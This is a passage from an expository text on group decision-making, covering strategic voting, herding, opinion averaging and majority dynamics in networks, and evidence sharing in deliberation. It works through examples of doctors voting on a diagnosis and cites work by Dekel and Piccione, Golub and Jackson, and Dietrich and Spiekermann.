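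Suppose five doctors vote on whether a patient is infected, each using the earlier test that catches 80 percent of infections but clears only 60 percent of healthy patients. Ines's result is positive, so with even starting odds she thinks infection is twice as likely as not. But if the others vote according to their tests, her vote will decide the outcome only when they have two positive and two negative results. Her own result then makes three positives out of five, which, as calculated earlier, leaves the patient slightly more likely to be healthy, so she should vote "healthy".

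If Ines always votes "healthy" and the others follow their tests, the panel's reliability rises from 0.812 to 0.820, while her own accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Her vote helps correct a rule under which the panel declares patients infected too readily. But if all five doctors did the same, the panel would be right only half of the time, so they need to agree on who will ignore the test. Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, prove that this division of roles is the best arrangement when voters share a goal and have signals of two kinds, provided that nobody uses a favourable signal as a reason to vote against a proposal.

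The incentive is stronger if a conviction requires a unanimous jury, a case that Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed in 1998. A juror's vote then matters only if all the others vote "guilty". Suppose there are twelve jurors with competence 0.7, and eleven of them vote according to their own evidence. If all eleven vote "guilty", the odds of guilt are more than 4,000 to 1 even if the twelfth juror's evidence points to innocence. The twelfth juror should therefore vote "guilty" too. A secret ballot does not remove this incentive, because the juror can reason this way without seeing the other votes.

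### Voting in turn for a shared verdict

A shared goal can also stop a herd. Suppose the seven doctors vote in turn, again with tests that are equally accurate in both states. Ines and Jonas say "infected", but Karim's test is negative. If he wants to be right himself, he should follow them. If he cares only about the panel's verdict and expects everyone else to vote according to their tests, he should vote "healthy", because his vote will decide the outcome only if the other six split three to three, when their tests cancel out and leave only his.

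Everyone after Karim can reason the same way, and if they do, the panel is right with probability 0.874, the same as if all seven had voted at once. Karim, however, is right less often than if he had followed. Dekel and Piccione prove more generally that if voters are alike and it is in their interest to use their private information in a simultaneous vote, it is also in their interest to use it the same way when voting in any order. Later voters know more, but what they have learned does not matter in the one case where their own vote changes the result.

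But *Herding with collective preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2012) shows that another outcome is also stable, in which people with a shared goal vote exactly as if each cared only about being right personally. If Karim expects everyone after him to follow a two-vote lead whatever he does, his vote cannot change the verdict, so he has no reason to vote against the lead.

Ali and Kartik prove that Jonas gains nothing by contradicting his own test to prevent a herd, if the others herd in the usual way. With a positive test, he could say "healthy" so that later doctors would keep using their own tests. Suppose he does, and Karim and Lena then also say "healthy", giving that answer a two-vote lead. The actual tests are two positive and two negative, so Jonas has no reason to prefer the verdict he helped bring about.

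With seven doctors, herding again lowers the panel's reliability from 0.874 to 0.834. Whether people herd depends on what they expect of one another. Ali and Kartik note that people can herd without complicated reasoning about decisive votes, and that even a slight wish to cast a correct vote themselves gives them a definite reason to follow the herd. They suggest that herding may explain why early results in American primary elections influence later ones. Dekel and Piccione doubt that cascades are the real issue in primaries, though their results cover only votes between two options.

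The order of voting can matter if voters use their votes as a code. In one of Dekel and Piccione's examples, three people vote by majority on a proposal that is worthwhile only if all three have favourable evidence. The first votes "no" if her evidence is favourable and "yes" if it is not. If she votes "yes", the others both vote "no", and if she votes "no", they follow their own evidence. The proposal then passes exactly when it should, which no simultaneous vote could achieve.

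The order of voting can also matter if some voters are better informed than others. Dekel and Piccione report that when people share a goal and have signals of two kinds, it is best for the better informed to vote first, provided their signals can be ranked from most to least informative. This reverses the custom of letting junior judges speak first. They contrast this result with a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen, in which speakers mainly want to appear well informed and it is best for the less informed to speak first.

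### Paying for accuracy or agreement

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, tested how people's goals affect herding. Participants tried to identify which of two states a random draw had selected. Each received a private signal and then announced a decision, in random order, after hearing all the earlier ones. The experiment compared three ways of paying them:

| What earned the money | Result |
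|---|---|
| A correct decision of one's own | Cascades formed, as in an earlier experiment by Anderson and Holt |
| A correct decision by the majority | Far fewer cascades formed |
| Mainly agreement with the majority, and to a lesser extent a correct decision | Substantial cascades formed |

In theory, people with a shared goal can either herd or use their own signals. Under majority pay in this experiment, they more often used their own signals. This supports List and Pettit's assumption that free-riding depends on what members want, and suggests that a committee can reduce herding by rewarding members for the group's accuracy instead of their own.

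In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) are sceptical of explanations that attribute a group's success to irrational members. They similarly argue that cascades are better understood as a problem of cooperation. On this view, a doctor who reports a test result that contradicts the herd may be helping the group rather than reasoning badly.

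## Copying and averaging in networks

Most people in the models so far work out what a colleague's vote reveals before learning from it. This is hardly possible in a large network, because an opinion may have passed through dozens of people and may partly be the listener's own opinion coming back. People may instead follow a simple rule, such as averaging the opinions around them, siding with most of their contacts or copying whomever they happen to meet. The group's reliability then depends heavily on who listens to whom.

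### Averaging until everyone agrees

The usual model of averaging goes back to a 1974 paper by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Everyone starts with an estimate and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, possibly including their own. The weights reflect how much attention each person gives each source, and they never change. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) asked when this process leads a large group to the truth.

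In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, the first of three people gives equal weight to the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. Let these be Ines, Jonas and Karim, who are estimating what percentage of a hospital's patients are infected:

| Round | Ines | Jonas | Karim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
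| 3 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 25 | 15 |
| Limit | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The simple average of their first estimates is 30, but they settle on 24 because their first estimates end up with unequal weights. Each weight measures a person's long-run influence, which depends on how much attention others pay them and how influential those others are. Jonas gives all his attention to Ines, and nobody else listens to her, so her influence equals his. Karim gets half of Ines's attention and nobody else's, so he has half her influence. The weights must add up to 1, so they are 0.4 for Ines, 0.4 for Jonas and 0.2 for Karim.

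In some networks, the estimates never settle. If Karim listened to Ines instead of Jonas, for example, the estimates would swing back and forth for ever. This cannot happen in a network where every opinion can eventually reach everyone and at least one person gives some weight to their own current estimate.

Suppose the first estimates have independent errors with the same variance and no bias. If person *i* has influence *s*ᵢ, the consensus is as accurate as the plain average of this many independent estimates:

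$$\text{effective number of judgements} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

For the three doctors this is 2.8, so they lose very little through their lopsided habits. In large groups the loss can be much greater. Golub and Jackson prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest individual influence shrinks to zero. This is because the sum of the squared influences lies between the square of the largest influence and the largest influence itself, so the sum shrinks to zero exactly when the largest influence does.

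When attention is mutual and people divide it equally among their contacts, influence is proportional to the number of contacts. In a ring where everyone averages their own estimate with those of two neighbours, all members have equal influence and no information is lost. If a head doctor talks with every colleague, the colleagues talk only with the head, and everyone also counts their own estimate, the head's influence stays above one third however many colleagues there are. The consensus is therefore never more accurate than the average of nine independent estimates.

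Attention need not be mutual. Suppose everyone gives 10 percent of their attention to the same newspaper columnist, and nobody else stands out. The columnist's influence depends on how much the columnist listens to others:

| Columnist's attention to others | Columnist's influence | Most the consensus can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.09 | 121 estimates |
| 10 percent | 0.50 | 4 estimates |
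| None | 1 | 1 estimate |

Golub and Jackson show more generally that averaging fails to reach the truth if a group of limited size keeps receiving some minimum share of everyone's attention, even indirectly. In the Bayesian model of Acemoglu and colleagues, famous people did not prevent learning, because others could allow for their influence, which people who average mechanically don't do. But the first row of the table shows that a failure in theory may hardly matter in practice, since 121 independent estimates are enough for most purposes.

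The condition is stricter than a yes-or-no decision requires. Suppose doctors with tests of accuracy 0.7 start with a belief of 0.7 or 0.3 that the patient is infected, depending on their test result. They average their beliefs until they agree, then vote for the more probable answer. Everyone votes alike, so a typical member is as reliable as the majority. If one person has influence *s* and nobody else has a noticeable share, a very large group can overrule that person's mistaken test when (1 − *s*) × 0.7 exceeds one half. This requires *s* to be below about 0.286, the same threshold as for followers of an opinion leader. The head doctor's influence of one third is above the threshold, so the group is right with probability only 0.70. With the columnist who listens only to others, the group is almost surely right.

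Even then, the group has far too little confidence in its answer. If the patient is infected, 70 percent of the doctors start at 0.7 and 30 percent at 0.3, so with equal influence they all end up giving infection a probability of 0.58. An ideal Bayesian who saw all the test results would be practically certain.

Most groups stop talking before they reach a consensus. Pivato considers people who average for a limited number of rounds and then vote. If a large group would have been reliable without talking, it remains reliable as long as the total weight that others give to any one person stays below a fixed limit. The head doctor breaks this condition, because every new colleague adds another half to the total. The theorem applies only when people submit their averaged opinions without rounding them to "yes" or "no". Pivato adds that the model leaves out anything people might learn from discussion,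 so it shows only that talking need not make a group worse.

DeGroot's model also assumes that everyone starts with an estimate. According to *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), networks that meet Golub and Jackson's condition may lose much of the evidence if some people start with no opinion. Each informed person's estimate then gets a weight roughly proportional to the number of people for whom that person is the nearest source, with well-connected people counting for more. Suppose only three people in a network of 100 have evidence, and everyone has the same number of contacts. If 80 people are nearest to the first and ten to each of the others, the consensus carries only as much information as about 1.5 independent estimates.

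### Siding with most of one's contacts

In a cruder process, each person has a yes-or-no opinion and, in every round, adopts the one most of their contacts held in the round before. To avoid ties, people include or leave out their own opinion so that they count an odd number of opinions. Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz (2012), in *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks*, assume that the first opinions are independent and equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. The whole group votes after some number of rounds.

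Mossel and colleagues prove that rounds of influence never lower the expected share of members who are right, whatever the network and the number of rounds. They cannot make the majority right more often, however, because no rule is right more often than a simple majority of the original opinions. When influence reverses that majority, it makes a right majority wrong more often than it makes a wrong one right.

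A ring shows both effects. Each person counts their own opinion and those of two neighbours, so two neighbours who agree never change their minds, while someone who disagrees with both neighbours gives in. Suppose nine doctors sit in a ring and five are right, but one of the five sits between two pairs who are wrong. That doctor gives in, and the correct majority of five to four becomes a wrong one. At competence 0.7, the possibility of such reversals lowers the majority's reliability from 0.901 to 0.894. Meanwhile each member becomes more accurate. For a very long ring, Mossel and colleagues derive the long-run accuracy of a member:

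$$\frac{2p^2-p^3}{1-p+p^2}$$

At competence 0.7 this is 0.806.

The majority of a very long ring is still almost surely right. Mossel and colleagues explain this with *social types*. Two people are of the same type if nobody could tell their positions in the network apart without names, so everyone in a ring is of the same type. However many rounds take place, the probability that the final majority is right approaches 1 as the smallest type in the network grows.

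The proof is based on how the final result changes as competence rises. At competence one half, the result is right half the time by symmetry. If one person's first opinion had a large effect on the result, everyone of the same type would have an equally large effect. So in a network where every type is large, either many people have some effect or nobody has much. A theorem about such systems then implies that reliability jumps from one half to nearly 1 when competence rises slightly above one half.

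A few people in a unique position can prevent this. In a simplified version of Mossel and colleagues' counterexample, one senior doctor talks with everyone, and very many junior doctors work in pairs. Each junior counts their own opinion, their partner's and the senior's. All the doctors have competence 0.7.

- If the senior starts out right, a pair ends up right unless both juniors were wrong, so 91 percent of pairs are right.
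- If the senior starts out wrong, a pair ends up right only if both juniors were right, so 49 percent of pairs are right.

After one round, both members of each pair agree and can outvote the senior, so no junior changes opinion again. The senior's first opinion therefore permanently decides the majority. A junior's accuracy has risen from 0.70 to 0.784, but the majority's reliability has fallen from almost 1 to 0.70.

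The loss is usually much smaller when people are more competent. At competence 0.9, a network of this kind needs six seniors, with juniors in groups of seven, and the chance that all six seniors start out wrong is one in a million. Mossel and colleagues also describe a network by Berger in which a group of at most 18 people who start with the same opinion can eventually convert everyone else, however large the population. At competence 0.7, the chance that 18 people all start out wrong is less than one in a billion. These examples show that large groups don't always become infallible, but only the network with a single senior poses a serious practical risk.

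Siding with the majority can also lead to unanimity. In many networks, a close-knit minority can keep its view forever because its members mostly listen to one another. Mossel and colleagues study expander graphs, which are networks where no large part is nearly cut off from the rest. They show that if everyone in such a network has the same number of contacts and the right answer starts with a big enough lead, the whole population almost surely ends up agreeing on it. A smaller lead is enough when people have more contacts.

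### Copying when some people never change

Everyone in these two processes is willing to change their mind, but political campaigns also have activists and party leaders who are not. Braha and de Aguiar (2025) study ordinary voters who copy others at random alongside a few committed voters, called zealots in this literature, who never change their minds.

Suppose there are *n* ordinary voters, *a* committed voters for the right answer and *b* for the wrong one. At each step, a randomly chosen ordinary voter adopts the current opinion of another randomly chosen person, who may be ordinary or committed. (Voters may also keep their opinions at some steps, which slows the process but does not affect the long run.) Let *k* be the number of ordinary voters who are currently right. It rises by one if a voter who is wrong copies someone who is right, and falls by one if the reverse happens:

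$$P(k \to k+1) = \frac{n-k}{n}\cdot\frac{k+a}{n-1+a+b}, \qquad P(k \to k-1) = \frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{n-k+b}{n-1+a+b}$$

Because *k* changes by at most one at a time, steps from *k* to *k* + 1 must in the long run be as frequent as steps back. If π(*k*) is the long-run probability of having *k* correct voters, then π(*k*) × P(*k* → *k* + 1) equals π(*k* + 1) × P(*k* + 1 → *k*), and therefore

$$\frac{\pi(k+1)}{\pi(k)} = \frac{(n-k)(k+a)}{(k+1)(n-k-1+b)}$$

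Multiplying these ratios together, starting from *k* = 0, and scaling the results so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$\pi(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{(a)_k\,(b)_{n-k}}{(a+b)_n}$$

Here (*a*)ₖ stands for the product *a*(*a* + 1)…(*a* + *k* − 1). The formula gives the Beta-binomial distribution, which is also the distribution of correct votes in Berg's urn when the urn starts with *a* white and *b* black balls. In a very large electorate, the share of correct votes therefore follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution.

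Take three committed voters for the right answer and two for the wrong one. A typical ordinary voter is right with probability 3/5. The correlation between any two ordinary voters is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), or one sixth, whatever the size of the electorate. The table compares voters who copy everyone with voters who copy only the committed five, and so vote independently:

| Ordinary voters | Majority if they copy everyone | Majority if they copy only the committed |
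|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.643 | 0.683 |
| 21 | 0.672 | 0.826 |
| 101 | 0.684 | 0.979 |
| Limit | 0.6875 | 1 |

Braha and de Aguiar prove that, when the right answer has more committed supporters, the majority of a very large electorate is always more reliable than a single voter. They conclude that social interaction amplifies weak signals. However, comparing 0.6875 with 0.60 makes social influence look better than it is, because it attributes to copying a gain that comes from counting many votes. The gain would have been far larger if the same people had listened only to the committed voters. In their 2026 paper, Braha and de Aguiar make this second comparison and prove that copying one another makes the majority less reliable in every odd-numbered group of three or more.

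Ordinary voters in this model have no evidence of their own. All the information comes from the committed voters, most of whom are assumed to support the right answer. If two of them supported the right answer and three the wrong one, the majority in a large group would be right with probability 0.3125 when people copied everyone, and almost never when they copied only the committed voters. Copying one another makes the larger committed camp less certain to win, which helps when that camp is wrong.

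To connect the model's votes to the truth, suppose the committed voters are five doctors, each with a test that is right with probability 0.7, who always stand by their results. The public has no tests. If each member of a very large public listens only to the doctors, the public's majority matches the doctors' majority and is right with probability 0.837, the best anyone could do with five tests. If members of the public also copy one another, this probability falls to 0.761. A typical member is right with probability 0.70 in both cases.

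Adding committed voters makes the majority more accurate, but enlarging the public does little. With 30 committed voters for the right option and 20 for the wrong one, the majority in a very large public where people copy everyone is right with probability 0.92. With 300 against 200, it is almost always right. Braha and de Aguiar point out that the model reproduces Condorcet's theorem when the number of committed voters is very large, because people then copy one another so rarely that their votes are nearly independent.

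### Contrarians and the shape of the network

In their 2026 paper, Braha and de Aguiar let people sometimes adopt the opposite of the opinion they encounter. If the number of committed voters is fixed, any lasting habit of this kind eventually ruins a growing electorate. Suppose there are again three committed voters against two, and ordinary voters do the opposite of what they see 1 percent of the time:

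| Ordinary voters | A typical voter is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 1,001 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 10,001 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Occasional mistakes in copying are enough to cause this, because doing the opposite 1 percent of the time has the same effect as tossing a coin 2 percent of the time. In a huge electorate, people meet the five committed voters so rarely that these random choices outweigh their influence. If voters copied only the committed voters, with the same error rate, each would be right with probability 0.598, and the majority in a very large group would almost surely be right.

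The collapse to one half depends on the number of committed voters staying small as the group grows. If committed supporters of the right and wrong answers instead equalled 3 percent and 2 percent of the number of ordinary voters, the same formulas would give a typical voter a 0.57 probability of being right in any large group, and the majority would become almost certain to be right as the group grew.

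The number of people each voter talks to also matters, because people with fewer peers to copy spend more of their time listening to the sources of information. Braha and de Aguiar use an approximation for random networks in which everyone hears the committed voters but talks with only some of the ordinary voters. If each of 501 ordinary voters has about eight ordinary voters as contacts, each committed voter has as much effect as 62 would if everyone talked with everyone. With three committed voters against two, the majority's reliability is then about 0.998 if people copy without contrarian responses, compared with 0.687 if everyone talks with everyone.

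To isolate the effect of a network's shape, Braha and de Aguiar simulated four kinds of network and reduced the weight of the committed voters to offset the effect just described. Each network had 501 ordinary voters, with about eight contacts per person. They varied the share of the time that people copied what they saw, rather than opposing it, from 80 to 100 percent.

- **Random networks** gave almost the same results as a population in which everyone talks with everyone.
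- **Networks with hubs**, where a few people have very many contacts, had more strongly correlated votes and a less reliable majority. The hubs acted as additional opinion leaders.
- **Rings**, where people talk only with those nearby, had less correlated votes and a more reliable majority.
- **Small-world networks**, which are rings with a few ties redirected to random people, also did better than random networks. Their advantage was greatest when 1 percent of ties were redirected and shrank as this rose to 20 percent.

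In another comparison, with five committed voters on one side and two on the other, the majority was more reliable than a typical voter in all four networks, but less reliable than it would have been if ordinary voters had not influenced one another. Local ties therefore reduced the damage from copying but did not eliminate it.

### When everyone has some evidence

The committed-voter model leaves out the evidence that ordinary people have of their own. *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well* (Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes, 2018) includes it in simulations of groups of 4 to 100 agents in small-world networks. In each of 50 rounds, an agent had a 20 percent chance of receiving outside evidence and a 50 percent chance of communicating. Agents told their contacts that a claim was true if they gave it a probability above 0.8, said it was false if they gave it a probability below 0.2,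 and otherwise said nothing.

The agents updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they did not know the network or the paths by which opinions had reached them. They judged a source's reliability by how well its messages fitted what they already believed. Each agent had a "shadow" agent that received the same outside evidence but never communicated, so differences between the two groups could come only from communication.

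Communication made individual agents more accurate but their majority less accurate. When each piece of evidence was right with probability 0.55, the majority of communicating agents was right almost 20 percentage points less often than the majority of shadow agents, even in the largest groups. The groups had plenty of evidence, since 100 agents received about 1,000 pieces in total. As in the committed-voter model, the majority of communicating agents was still more accurate than the typical communicating agent.

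When Hahn and colleagues swapped the two rates, so that evidence arrived more often than messages, individuals became more accurate and the gain from voting over individual accuracy grew. Agents that tried to judge the reliability of their sources did about as well as simpler agents that gave every source a fixed reliability of 0.66.

Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, report that in other networks too, more connections can make groups less competent, as can clustering (the tendency of a person's contacts to be in contact with one another). This seems to conflict with Braha and de Aguiar's results, in which rings did well even though they are highly clustered. The difference may be due to how people treat repeated opinions. Unlike someone who copies one contact at a time, an agent that treats each message as fresh evidence becomes more confident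 when several contacts repeat the same claim, even though messages in a tight cluster often have a common origin.

Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, found with two computer models that more contact can help a group both to agree and to find the truth, but does not always do so. Angere and Olsson (2016), writing about scientific communication in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, note that studies in fields from social psychology to economics persistently undermine the seemingly obvious idea that everyone should be as connected as possible. In the simulations by Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes, people who wanted only to be right themselves had good reason to communicate, but an official who wanted a reliable vote would have done better to poll people who had not communicated.

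## Deliberation: exchanging evidence before the vote

The simulated agents of Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes sent one another verdicts, so they could not tell when several messages were based on the same evidence. When doctors exchange the evidence itself, they can recognise a test result they have already seen. But the vote may still count that result several times, because it affects the ballot of every doctor who knows it. Whether deliberation helps the majority therefore depends on how widely each piece of evidence spreads.

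### Sharing and absorbing

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model this spread. They use a number to represent each piece of evidence from a source, such as a witness report, a statistic or an argument. The number's sign shows which answer the evidence favours, and its size shows how strongly. Each person has access to some of the sources, adds up their numbers and votes for the answer that the sum favours, or abstains if the sum is zero.

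Simple addition turns out to be what Bayes' rule requires here. The model assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that each number equals +1 or −1, depending on which answer is correct, plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The errors are independent. Then

$$\log(\text{odds in favour of the positive answer}) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2} \times \text{sum of the evidence}$$

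Dietrich and Spiekermann use σ = 2 in their simulations. At that value, one source points to the right answer with probability 0.691, much like the doctors' tests, and five sources together do so with probability 0.868.

In deliberation, each person first shares each of their sources with some probability. Anyone who lacks a shared source then absorbs it with some probability, and the person who shared it keeps it. Both probabilities can vary between people and between sources, and they reflect ability as well as willingness. For example, a juror may be unable to put an impression of the defendant's face into words, or to follow a colleague's statistical argument.

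### Three ways to waste evidence

Suppose three sources of evidence on whether a patient is infected have values of −0.5, +0.3 and +1.0, where positive values favour infection. Ines knows the first source, Jonas the first and second, and Karim only the third. During the discussion Ines learns the second source, while Jonas and Karim end up knowing all three.

| | Sum before | Vote before | Sum after | Vote after |
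|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −0.5 | Healthy | −0.2 | Healthy |
| Jonas | −0.2 | Healthy | +0.8 | Infected |
| Karim | +1.0 | Infected | +0.8 | Infected |

The doctors first vote two to one for "healthy", although their evidence adds up to +0.8, which favours infection. After the discussion they vote two to one for "infected". With σ = 2, infection is only 60 percent probable given this total, so the new verdict may still be wrong, but it is more likely to be right than the first.

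Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish three failures that can make a majority go against its own evidence. One is overcounting widespread evidence. Here the first source influences two votes and each of the others only one. If each doctor had known a different source, they would have voted two to one for infection. Another is ignoring that some voters have stronger evidence than others. Karim's sum is twice as large as Ines's and five times as large as Jonas's, but all three votes count equally. Weighting each vote by the size of the voter's sum would have given +0.3 and the better verdict, even with the first source counted twice.

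These failures can even make a majority respond to evidence in the wrong direction. Suppose the three values are +0.1, 0 and −1.0, known to the same doctors as before. Ines and Jonas outvote Karim, and the panel says "infected". If the values change to −0.1, 0 and +1.0, the total rises from −0.9 to +0.9, yet the panel switches to "healthy".

The remaining failure concerns evidence that matters only in combination. Suppose there are two equally common blood types, and a transfusion is safe only if the donor and the patient have the same one. Ines knows the patient's type and Jonas knows the donor's. Neither has any evidence about safety, but together they could settle the question. Evidence can also change direction when combined. In an example that Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt from Barelli and colleagues, voters want to accept a candidate only if the candidate is a centrist. One voter has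 noisy evidence that the candidate is far left, and another has noisy evidence that the candidate is far right. Each would reject the candidate, but the two errors probably cancel, so the combined evidence suggests that the candidate is a centrist.

Adding up separate numbers cannot represent such cases, so Dietrich and Spiekermann extend the model to let people evaluate whole sets of evidence. They call a set complementary if its joint weight, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, differs from the sum of the separate weights of its items. The failure occurs when the group has such a set but some member lacks part of it. Discussion cannot create this failure for evidence the group already has, provided nobody forgets anything. This is reassuring, but the analysis shows only where the failure occurs, not how many wrong verdicts it causes.

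### What deliberation adds in a large group

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove one jury theorem for groups that vote without deliberating and another for groups that deliberate first. In both, the number of sources is fixed, so the majority can never be more reliable than someone who knows them all. With five sources and σ = 2, this limit is 0.868. Jurors who share one body of evidence face a limit for the same reason.

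Without deliberation, a growing group is guaranteed to approach the ceiling if each person's chance of knowing each source stays above a certain level. For five sources the level is about 0.871, the fifth root of one half, and few real groups are that well informed. Above this level, each person is more likely than not to know all five sources, so in a very large group most people do, and they all vote for the answer that the total evidence favours.

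Deliberation gives people a second chance to learn each source. In a very large group where newcomers keep contributing, every source will be shared by someone, so a person misses a source only if they neither find it themselves nor absorb it when it is shared. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, people find each source with probability 0.2 and absorb a shared one with probability 0.85, so they miss it with probability 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Deliberation therefore raises a person's chance of knowing all five sources from 0.0003 to 0.53, which is just enough for the majority to reach the ceiling as the group grows.

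Even perfect deliberation may not make the group much more accurate than voting without discussion. If each member of a very large group knew just one of the five sources, chosen at random, the majority would vote for the answer that most of the sources supported. It would be right with probability 0.825, so perfect deliberation could add only about four percentage points.

A group's shortfall from the ceiling has two parts. The *information gap* comes from sources that nobody in the group knows. The *efficiency gap* arises because the majority makes poor use of the sources that somebody does know. If nine people each have a 0.2 chance of knowing each source, perfect use of their evidence would give a reliability of 0.849, so the information gap is 0.02. With 25 people it is below 0.001. Recruiting more people closes the information gap. Deliberation can narrow the efficiency gap, and it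 can also narrow the information gap if it produces new evidence, for example when someone hears two arguments and thinks of a third.

### When partial sharing does harm

The theorems describe very large groups and do not guarantee that deliberation helps a committee. Dietrich and Spiekermann found four kinds of situation in which it can make the majority less reliable:

- Members start with private evidence that overlaps little or not at all.
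- Members rarely share evidence but readily absorb whatever others share.
- Some evidence is much easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

Private evidence is the most surprising case, because it is Condorcet's own and the one in which people seem to have the most to learn from one another. If nine people each know one source that nobody else knows, and they vote without talking, each source influences one vote, the errors are independent, and the majority is right with probability 0.890.

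Now suppose one person shares a source and the other eight take it into account. Each of the eight now has twice as much evidence and is right with probability 0.760 instead of 0.691. But the shared source affects all nine votes, while each other source still affects only one. If the right answer is the positive one, private sources have an average value of +1. In 16 percent of cases, the shared source is below −1. Each of the eight is then more likely than not to have private evidence too weak to outweigh it, so the majority is likely to be wrong. In a very large crowd where everyone has a private source, sharing one of them with everybody lowers the probability that the majority is right from almost 1 to 0.841.

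As more sources become public, their errors start to cancel and the group recovers:

| Sources that all nine people learn | A typical member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.691 | 0.890 |
| 1 | 0.753 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.826 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 0.868 |
| 7 | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| 9 | 0.933 | 0.933 |

Each additional shared source makes the typical member more accurate, but the majority is less accurate than before deliberation until members share six sources. It becomes more accurate than before only if they share more than six.

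The other three situations have the same cause. Suppose each of nine people knows each of five sources with probability 0.2, and shares each source they know with probability 0.1. The group then shares no sources 40 percent of the time and exactly one source another 40 percent. If everyone absorbs that one source, it dominates the vote. Much the same happens if people know many things but can easily explain only one striking figure, or if they explain everything but their colleagues understand only that figure. Overcounting also tends to reinforce itself, because a source is more likely to come up when more people know it. With the same sharing probability, a source that one person knows comes up with probability 0.10, and a source that four people know with probability 0.34.

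### How much sharing is enough

Dietrich and Spiekermann ran a million simulated rounds for each situation, usually with nine people, five sources and σ = 2. They measured overcounting by how unequally the sources were spread, and inequality between voters by how much their sums differed in size. When everybody shared often, and neither people nor sources differed in how easily evidence passed, deliberation made the majority more reliable and reduced inequality between voters in every scenario they report, including one where it increased overcounting.

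Overcounting increased in all four harmful examples. Inequality between voters rose only in rare cases, and in those cases the majority became less reliable only if overcounting also rose. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore recommend deliberation that is *participatory*, meaning that everyone shares a substantial part of what they know, and *neutral*, meaning that no source is easier to share or absorb than another. Participation need not be equal, so some people may speak or listen more than others.

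Dietrich and Spiekermann offer this as a conjecture, and much depends on how much sharing counts as substantial. They suggest a sharing probability above 0.5 as one possible threshold. In a 2022 talk about the same work, they used a probability of exactly one half in their example of harmful deliberation with private evidence. If the nine people in the table share at that rate and absorb everything they hear, the majority's reliability falls from 0.890 to 0.858. Deliberation stops doing harm only when the sharing probability reaches about 0.7.

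Exceptions also occur when evidence is very unevenly distributed. Suppose three experts know all five sources and the other six members know nothing and abstain. The experts' verdict is right with probability 0.868. If discussion leaves the other six with the same single source, they will outvote the experts whenever that source points against the experts' verdict, and the panel's probability of being right will fall to 0.691.

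Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that classical jury theorems have made deliberation look less useful than it is by assuming completely private evidence, which they consider artificial. They are right about juries, but the assumption is more realistic for specialists who examine different samples or sites. If such a group has time to share only a few findings, it can keep its reliability at 0.890 by counting the judgements its members recorded before the discussion.

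### Disclosing evidence to persuade

People in a meeting often speak because they think the group is about to make a mistake. Ding and Pivato (2021), in *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, assume that explaining evidence takes effort, so people disclose it only when they disagree with the current majority, and only if it supports their own current view. In their model, everyone wants the group to be right, and nobody lies. The group can see how its members would vote, but people change their minds only in response to evidence. Discussion ends when no dissenter has anything left to disclose.

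The three doctors with one test each show how this works. Ines and Jonas have positive results and Karim has a negative one:

1. The majority says "infected". Karim disagrees and discloses the negative test.
2. Ines and Jonas each now know of one positive and one negative test, so they are undecided. Karim's vote alone makes "healthy" the group's answer.
3. Ines does not accept that answer and discloses her positive test. The public evidence is now balanced, so she and Karim are both undecided.
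4. Jonas still has a private positive test and votes "infected", which becomes the group's answer. Nobody who disagrees has more evidence, so the discussion ends.

The doctors reach the verdict that the three tests together support, although Jonas never disclosed his. If they had run out of time after Karim spoke, they would have reached the wrong verdict based on one shared test.

Ding and Pivato prove that discussion in which dissenters speak one at a time always leads to the verdict that full disclosure would produce if three conditions hold. People's private evidence must not overlap. At least one person's private evidence must be evenly balanced, so that the public evidence can sway them. Either the public evidence must start out balanced, or somebody must disagree with it from the start. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the three doctors reach the full-disclosure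 verdict even though none of them has evenly balanced private evidence.

If all dissenters speak in the same round, before anyone has time to reconsider, the guarantee covers only groups with at most four people whose private evidence leans one way, and it needs further assumptions. This is because public evidence can move too far at once. Suppose several people disclose their tests together, and the public total is now five more positive tests than negative ones. Two doctors each have undisclosed tests with four more negatives than positives. Both still think infection more likely, so neither objects, but their combined evidence would bring the total to −3. When people speak one at a time, the total moves in single steps, and those with contrary evidence object before it has gone so far.

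Partial disclosure is less dangerous here than in Dietrich and Spiekermann's model because the people who speak are those whose evidence the group is failing to use. But undecided people must speak too, as Chingoma and Haret's *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* shows with an example, adapted here to the doctors. Ines has one positive test, Jonas has two and Karim has two negative ones. The majority correctly says "infected". Karim then discloses both negative tests at once. Ines switches to "healthy", so she no longer wants to argue for infection, and Jonas becomes undecided. If Jonas also stays silent because he has no clear favourite, the panel settles on "healthy", with three positive tests undisclosed. If he objects that infection is just as likely and discloses his tests, the panel returns to the better answer.

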